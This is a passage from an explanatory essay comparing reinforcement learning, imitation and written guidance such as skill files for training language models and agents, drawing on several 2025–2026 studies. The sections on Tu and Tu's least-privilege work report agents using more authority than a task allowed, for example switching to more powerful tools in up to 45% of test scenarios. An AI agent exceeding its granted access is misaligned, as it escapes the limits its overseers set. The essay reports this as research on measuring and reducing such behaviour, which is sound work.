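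A second experiment tried to separate ways of reasoning from knowledge. The researchers had a larger model, QwQ-32B, write solutions only to problems that the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training on these solutions raised the small model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but the untrained model caught up when given enough attempts. DeepSeek's own model of the same size, trained on R1's 800,000 examples, stayed ahead, solving 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. Kim and colleagues conclude that solutions extend the range of problems a model can solve only when they bring new knowledge. That may be right, but the number of examples could also explain the difference, since DeepSeek's model had more than 25 times as many.

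In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues compared RL with distillation on the same starting models and questions. RL beat distillation in almost all cases, and distillation followed by RL did best. *SPEAR* (2026) found that the result depends on the task. Imitating a teacher's explanations generally helped with mathematics but lowered Qwen3-4B's score on common-sense questions from 83.95% to 80.90%. The large advantage DeepSeek found for imitation therefore does not generalize, and it probably owed much to R1's strength as a teacher.

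### A rule that fits in one line

Imitation did much worse in an experiment where the skill was easy to state. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did.

In the first stage, the model saw a function's definition and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the questions, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. Without the definitions, the model had to rely on what it had learned about each function.

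The second stage used problems that combined two functions, with the definitions still hidden. One copy of the model trained on these problems with RL and earned a reward for the right output. Another copy attempted the same kind of problem, trained on its own correct answers, and repeated this for several rounds. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

One three-function problem asks for func_10(func_14(func_2(x))), where x is "htoek". The rule is to start with the innermost function and pass each result to the next one out:

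1. func_2 removes the vowels, leaving "htk".
2. func_14 doubles every letter, giving "hhttkk".
3. func_10 alternates lower and upper case, giving "hHtTkK".

A model trained only by imitation changed the case of the original word and stopped at "hToEk". A model that had practised single functions with RL left out the doubling and answered "hTk". The model that had practised pairs with RL first doubled the letters of the original word, then corrected itself and got the right answer.

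| Functions in the problem | RL on single functions | Imitation on pairs | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 15% | 64% |
| 3 | near 0% | at most 2.6% | 27% |

RL on problems that combined two functions raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised combining more than two. RL on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on longer problems, so the model had to practise combining functions to get better at it.

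The mistakes changed too. On three-function problems, the other models ignored all but one function more than half the time, and most of their remaining failures came from misreading how the functions were combined. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common failure was a mistake in applying one of the functions.

These results support the view that RL adds abilities to a model rather than only selecting among those it already has. On five-function problems, a model trained with RL on both single functions and pairs beat the model from the first stage by about 4 percentage points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in ordinary mathematics, where extra attempts let the starting model catch up.

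### Whether the skill carried over

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. None of the models had practised Countdown with RL, but some had learned its basics by imitation.

Those models solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs solved about 6% and the others almost none. A model trained on pairs that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

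So the skill transferred to one other task, and only where the model already had the basic skills. But "start with the innermost function" doesn't help in Countdown, because the player has to choose the operations. RL must have taught something broader that the written rule leaves out, perhaps a habit of tracking intermediate results and continuing until every part of the problem is done.

### Why successful attempts can teach bad steps

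Llama's pretraining data included a great deal of code, so RL may have strengthened an existing but weak ability to combine functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (July 2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small network from scratch on an invented language of 20 letters.

The language has rules for shrinking strings. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". Pretraining covered only single steps like these, in both directions. The network then had to shrink a long word to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, writing out every step would exceed that limit, so the network needed shortcuts such as going from "bae" straight to "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a shortcut that broke the rules could still earn it.

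The pretrained network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training it to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster than RL at first, but the gains soon levelled off. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step. They found that imitation produced many invalid shortcuts, while the shortcuts RL produced were mostly valid.

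Suppose the network makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. An invalid step appears in one of the two successes and in five of the six failures. Imitation discards the failures and trains on both successes, including the invalid step. GRPO pushes the probability of a step up or down according to

share of successes with the step − share of failures with the step

which here is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so the step becomes less likely. With unlimited attempts and very small updates, the two methods would change the weights in the same direction. The difference comes from learning from a few attempts at a time.

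Something similar may have made imitation less effective in the string experiment. A model that skips "remove the vowels" still gets the right answer if the string has no vowels, and imitation then trains it to skip the function. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the model would have learned much more from the RL-trained model's solutions, but Yuan and colleagues did not try this. Their experiment shows that a model's own early successes were poor training examples, but it does not show that examples cannot teach the skill.

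RL also needed the right pretraining. The invented-language network reliably developed valid shortcuts only if its pretraining had included many shrinking steps in a row. When pretraining had a similar proportion of shrinking steps but fewer in a row, hardly any shortcuts appeared.

### Shortcuts that people could have written down

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems for which this method fitted within the limit, but rarely solved the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 longer problems within 16 attempts, always with valid shortcuts. In the table, "xor" means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

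| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) = X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) = X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) = X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X = X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model had learned operations that worked with new variables, and it extended them to a closely related case. It never used the last shortcut, which has a different structure.

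Here the researchers did write down part of what RL had taught, in a few lines. They don't report giving those lines to the model before RL, so we don't know how much of the gain the lines alone would have produced. RL on these problems never led the model to use the last line, a standard law of logic, though a prompt could easily supply it. For shortcuts like these, a good list might have worked as well as practice, or better.

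### Stated but not followed

A list would have been less useful to Llama. The expression func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) already specifies which functions to apply and in what order, and the model had learned what each one does, but it still usually failed. This obstacle is closer to the one in the sugar factory, where instruction improved people's answers about the system but not their control of it. AlphaZero's chess concepts present a different obstacle, because nobody has the words for them.

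The evidence for this has a weakness. Before the second stage, Llama had trained on about 116,000 examples that each used a single function. That could have taught it to stop after one, and RL may have partly undone this habit. Yuan and colleagues do not report adding a reminder to work from the inside out or a worked example with two functions, either of which might have helped. The experiment therefore shows that a correct statement of a task can be insufficient, but it does not rule out that better-written text would have been enough.

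Researchers can sometimes tell from the rollouts whether a prompt failed because it was incomplete or because the model could not carry it out. If the model follows the prompt and still goes wrong, the prompt is probably incomplete or mistaken. If the model states the right procedure and then skips a step, more instructions of the same kind are unlikely to help much.

### Would a stronger reader need the practice?

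A stronger model would probably need no further practice for the string problems. Given the definitions, it could trace nested functions one by one, as programmers do. It could also write and run a short program, though Yuan and colleagues' questions did not allow that. The model in their experiment thus needed practice partly because it was an 8-billion-weight model from 2024.

But today's stronger models became good at using written instructions partly through RL on mathematics and programming. The Countdown result suggests how this could happen, since practice on one task improved performance on another. A prompt that works on such a model relies on that earlier practice, as Ryle's regress suggests. Better models may let people replace more of the next RL run with text, but that wouldn't show that text could have replaced the earlier runs.

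Long tasks could also bring the problem back. Suppose a model carries out each step of a written procedure correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. It will finish a three-step task 97% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To finish the longer task 90% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Instructions can help by telling the model to check its work, if it is good at finding its own mistakes. If it isn't, it will still need to become more reliable at carrying out the steps, even though the procedure may be complete and the model may understand every line.

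## Agents given written guidance and agents trained by reward

*Agents* do most long tasks, in which one wrong step can ruin the result. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly instead of giving a single answer. It writes an action, such as a command, a mouse click or a request to another program. Software called the *harness* carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next action. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses for programming. RL trains agents the same way it trains models to give single answers, except that a rollout may contain dozens of actions.

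### How written guidance reaches an agent

Developers can put advice in the system prompt, but an agent that does many kinds of work would need a very long one. They often divide the advice into *skills* instead, which are folders that each contain a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The harness shows the model each skill's name and a one-line description, and the model opens the ones that seem relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, with a median instruction file of about 1,200 tokens.

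Agents can also read playbooks and other memories of their own attempts. In some systems, a program chooses what the agent reads. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a system that finds skills for the type of task and adds them to the agent's input before each action, along with the task, the last few actions and their results, and the current situation.

### A skill file and an RL run on the same tasks

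Liu, He and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. They used one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in ALFWorld, a simulated house where an agent might have to find a laptop and look at it under a desk lamp. The skill file describes household procedures.

| Version of the agent | Completed, out of 274 tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.4% |
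| Starting model with the skill file | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes with the file, tested without it | 83.9% |
| RL, without the file | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning as above, with corrected examples, then RL | 96.4% |

The skill file recovered 53% of RL's gain. The third row helps explain the remaining 47%. The researchers let the model attempt training tasks with the file in its input, then fine-tuned it on the successful attempts with the file removed. The fine-tuned model did better without the file than the original had done with it. The model could evidently follow the file's procedures, but not consistently, and training on its own successes made it more consistent.

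The file still improved the results of that training. Fine-tuning on 773 successes that the model had achieved with the file gave 82.5%, compared with 54.7% for the same number achieved without it. However, in 16% of test tasks, the model fine-tuned on successes achieved with the file referred to guidance that was no longer in its input. The researchers excluded sentences that referred to the guidance from the training behind the last row.

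Liu and colleagues did not search for a better skill file, so 53% may understate what text could do for this model.

### Using no more access than a task needs

Security engineers advise giving a program only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) used RL to teach Qwen3.5-4B this principle. They rated each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing files, reading secrets and reaching outside systems, and set a limit on each kind for every task.

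Suppose an agent's task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, so the limit for changing files is 0. If the agent applies the patch and that action is rated 0.6, it exceeds the limit by 0.6 and loses some reward, even if the patch works. In a *safe success*, the agent completes the task, checks the necessary evidence, changes nothing it shouldn't, and stays within its limits.

Training used 1,500 tasks with eight rollouts each. Tu and Tu then tested both models on 206 other tasks, eight times each, with three prompts:

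| Prompt | Starting model, safe success | RL-trained model, safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61.65% | 97.63% |
| Full prompt without the advice on least privilege | 60.92% | 97.63% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% |

RL added 36 points, and the written advice on least privilege added less than one. But the advice could add little, because the starting model completed a task while exceeding its limits in only 3.9% of attempts. RL reduced this to 0.7%, but about 33 of its 36 points came from raising the share of completed tasks from 65.5% to 98.4%. RL therefore mainly taught the model to complete the tasks, which advice about restraint was unlikely to do.

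Some of what the model lacked may have been easy to state as an instruction. On one family of tasks with unfamiliar tools, the starting model succeeded in 220 of 440 attempts and the RL-trained model in all 440. A single misunderstanding that affected half of the tasks could explain the even split. Tu and Tu did not optimise the prompt, and adding a sentence to it might have corrected the misunderstanding.

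The 97.63% score also comes from the best of three training runs, chosen using the same 206 tasks. The other two runs reached about 86%, partly because their models wrote malformed requests to some unfamiliar tools. The typical gain from this training may therefore be closer to 25 points than 36.

The RL-trained model depended little on the prompt it had trained with. Shortening that prompt to one line roughly doubled the rate of completed tasks with excess authority, but only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

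### Experts' habits turned into instructions

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions could make an agent work more like an expert. They used seven competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. They compared 430 records of people's work with the work of Codex, an agent that ran a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, for twelve hours at a time. They then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens based on the differences and gave the agent a seven-question self-check every half hour.

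Much of the prompt is about validation and ensembles. Competitors estimate a model's accuracy on new data by setting aside some of the training data. They either set aside the same part every time (a single hold-out) or divide the data into K parts and set aside each in turn (K-fold validation). An ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

| What the prompt asked for | What Codex did |
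|---|---|
| Keep adding models to the ensemble | Adjusted the weights of existing models about five times less often, close to the human rate |
| Start building an ensemble early | Gave ensembles about as much attention as people did |
| Begin with many small edits | Went from almost none to slightly more than the best competitors |
| Never use a single hold-out | Stopped completely, though the best competitors use one in about a quarter of their versions |
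| Use K-fold averaging and save the predictions | Hardly changed, because it already did this as often as people or more |
| Move between different kinds of work | Switched on 2.2% of steps, down from 7.1%; people switch on 13–14% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that an instruction works when it specifies a level the agent has not yet reached. A ban doesn't specify a level, so the agent went further than the experts did.

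The last row is the clearest failure, because the agent moved further from the human pattern despite having relevant advice. The prompt tells the agent to cycle through validation, features, models and ensembles, and the self-check covers whether it has been stuck on one kind of task. Yan and colleagues nevertheless place this behaviour among those that the prompt does not name directly.

Scores improved on five of the seven competitions. The last column shows the effect of the half-hourly reminders without the planning advice.

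| Competition | Better score is | Usual prompt | With advice | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commonlit | lower | 0.510 | 0.505, 0.517 | 0.512 |
| equity | higher | 0.675 | 0.670, 0.680 | 0.670 |
| gquest | higher | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| aes2 | higher | 0.771 | 0.817, 0.808 | 0.796 |
| hms | lower | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| ranzcr | higher | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| amex | higher | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |

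The two largest gains, on ranzcr and amex, started from near failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 on ranzcr, and the amex run with the usual prompt made only five recorded changes to its code. The advice may have kept these runs from failing without making the agent much more expert. Yan and colleagues write that reminders alone never beat the usual prompt, but their figures show small gains on gquest, aes2 and ranzcr. Each condition had at most two runs, so these small gains could be due to chance.

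The study did not include an agent trained with RL, so its results show where this prompt fell short, but not whether RL would have done better.

### Two sentences about an unfamiliar screen

*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both instructions and RL, though on different models. Its agents operate a screen with a mouse. In one task, Drag, the agent must move a shape into the matching outline. In another, Ten-Choice, it must find which of ten identical objects hides a given message. In the harder versions of both tasks, moving the mouse shifts the view while the pointer stays in the centre, and the agent has to discover how sensitive the control is.

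Suppose the shape in Drag is 120 pixels from its outline. The agent needs a mouse command of 240 pixels if the shape moves half as far as commanded, and 80 pixels if it moves one and a half times as far. The first image looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to make a trial movement and compare the result with the command.

The researchers added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's prompt, an instruction to "first explore the environment" and a statement that the environment was egocentric, meaning that the view moves with the mouse. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on demonstrations and then with RL.

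| Agent | Ten-Choice | Drag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, usual prompt | 56% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, two added sentences | 82% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, starting model | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after demonstrations | 40.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after demonstrations and RL | 75.3% | 92.0% |

With the two sentences in its prompt, Astra scored 26 points higher in Ten-Choice and 20 points higher in Drag. This put it about level with the smaller model after RL in Ten-Choice, but it remained far behind in Drag. Astra's scores are approximate because they come from only 50 attempts per task.

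The difference may come from how much precision each task requires. In Ten-Choice, the agent can keep moving until the right message appears, whereas in Drag it has to put the shape in the right place before letting go. RL improved this kind of precision. The correlation between the size of the trained model's commands and the size the hidden sensitivity required rose from 0.61 after the demonstrations to 0.80 after RL.

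The comparison cannot show how much of the gain from RL could be recovered with written instructions, because nobody gave the two sentences to Qwen or trained Astra. The sentences also left out the useful part of the method, which is to make a short test movement, measure the result and scale the next command. An instruction to do this might have helped Astra much more.

### Who writes the skill file

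Li and colleagues tested human-written skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with the skills. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but 9.7 in mathematics, where models probably already know more of the procedures. Reviewers rejected skills that contained answers. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain is higher than an ordinary user should expect.

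Three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, while skills written by people raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated as fact. *SoK* (2026) reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

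The test was hard for the agents because they had to write each skill without solving the task, so they had no results to learn from. Feedback seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the skill. In *TextualRL* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 41.8 on spreadsheet tasks without a skill, 43.2 with a model-written skill, and 72.9 with a human-written one. It scored 80.7 with a skill from the optimiser SkillOpt, which keeps an edit only if it raises the score on separate tasks. Self-written playbooks were similarly unreliable until researchers tested which lessons helped.

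Feedback can come from a stronger agent's work instead of scores. In Yuan, Li and Gonzalez's *D-Skill* (2026), a stronger "teacher" and a weaker "student" attempt the same tasks. A third model compares each pair of attempts, without knowing which is right, and writes at most three lessons about how the two agents worked. Another step merges the lessons into a skill file for the student.

| Task and student | Student alone | With skill file | Teacher | Gap closed |
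|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 85% |
| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 89% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.0 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 86% |
| Chess puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 56.2 | 75% |

On spreadsheet tasks, lessons drawn only from the student's attempts closed 38% of the gap for Qwen, and lessons drawn only from the teacher's attempts closed 55%. Lessons drawn from comparing the two closed 85%. Seeing specific mistakes had similarly helped XCON's experts.

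These percentages are not shares of RL's gain, because the teacher is a different model. On spreadsheets and ALFWorld, the teacher also had its own skill file, so part of its lead came from text. The comparing model's input never included that file, but it could include behaviour that the file had produced. The chess result avoids this problem.

Part of the gap was also easy to describe. The student's spreadsheet skill file includes a warning to write computed values into cells instead of formulas, because the grader does not accept formulas. One such fact can raise the score by many points. But the skill file also did well compared with fine-tuning on the same teacher's work. After one pass over the spreadsheet attempts, the student scored 75.5% with the file and at most 55.5% with fine-tuning, which reached 72.3% after further passes. On ALFWorld, further fine-tuning did slightly better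 than the file. Unlike fine-tuning, D-Skill also used the student's attempts and a strong model to analyse them.

### How much, when and how reliably

The instructions in these studies often set a direction without specifying how far to go or when to stop. Codex, for example, stopped using single hold-outs entirely. In SkillsBench, human-written skills made 13 of the 87 tasks harder, typically because the skill prescribed one elaborate procedure without specifying when a simpler one would do.

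RL can correct this kind of mistake because it compares results. If an agent does best by using a single hold-out in a quarter of cases, rollouts that never use one will tend to score lower, and training will make the agent use them more often again. RL also trains reliability directly, because even an occasional failure lowers the reward.

This account fits many of the results, but text can sometimes specify amounts and timing. The D-Skill file for chess has a section on when to stop analysing, in which every rule must state what makes a shortcut safe and when not to take it. Several of the most helpful skills in SkillsBench came with scripts whose settings their authors had already tuned. A script does its part of the work exactly, even if the model follows instructions poorly. With the right skill, success on one task rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

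RL doesn't always find the right amount either. Lu and colleagues also had their agents rotate part of an image until it lined up with the rest. When the control was on an outer ring, the small model succeeded 11.3% of the time both before and after RL. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 56.7% of the time without any added training or advice.

Reliability is harder to teach through written instructions, at least for small models. Qwen3.5-4B failed a third of household tasks even with the right procedures in its input. Larger models do better with text alone. In *TextualRL*, an optimised skill file raised GPT-5.5's completion rate on ALFWorld tasks from 83.6% to 95.5%. Soft prompts also recovered most of RL's gain in fixing software bugs, so an agent can become more reliable without changes to its weights. However, those prompts contained no readable advice.

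Another test by Tu and Tu fits the account least well. ToolPrivBench checks whether an agent switches to a more powerful tool when an ordinary one fails temporarily. The table shows how often each version used more authority than it needed, across 544 scenarios:

| Version of the agent | Usual prompt | Told to limit its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After RL | 45.0% | 37.9% |
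| After RL on 400 further tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The first RL run made no difference here with the usual prompt, although the same model had shown near-perfect restraint on tasks like those in its training. Adding one written instruction then helped that model as much as a second RL run on 400 further tasks, half of which resembled this test. The instruction also became more effective with training, lowering the rate by 4 points in the starting model, 7 after the first RL run and 11 after the second. Here RL made the model better at following a written rule, but the model still needed the rule to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar tools.
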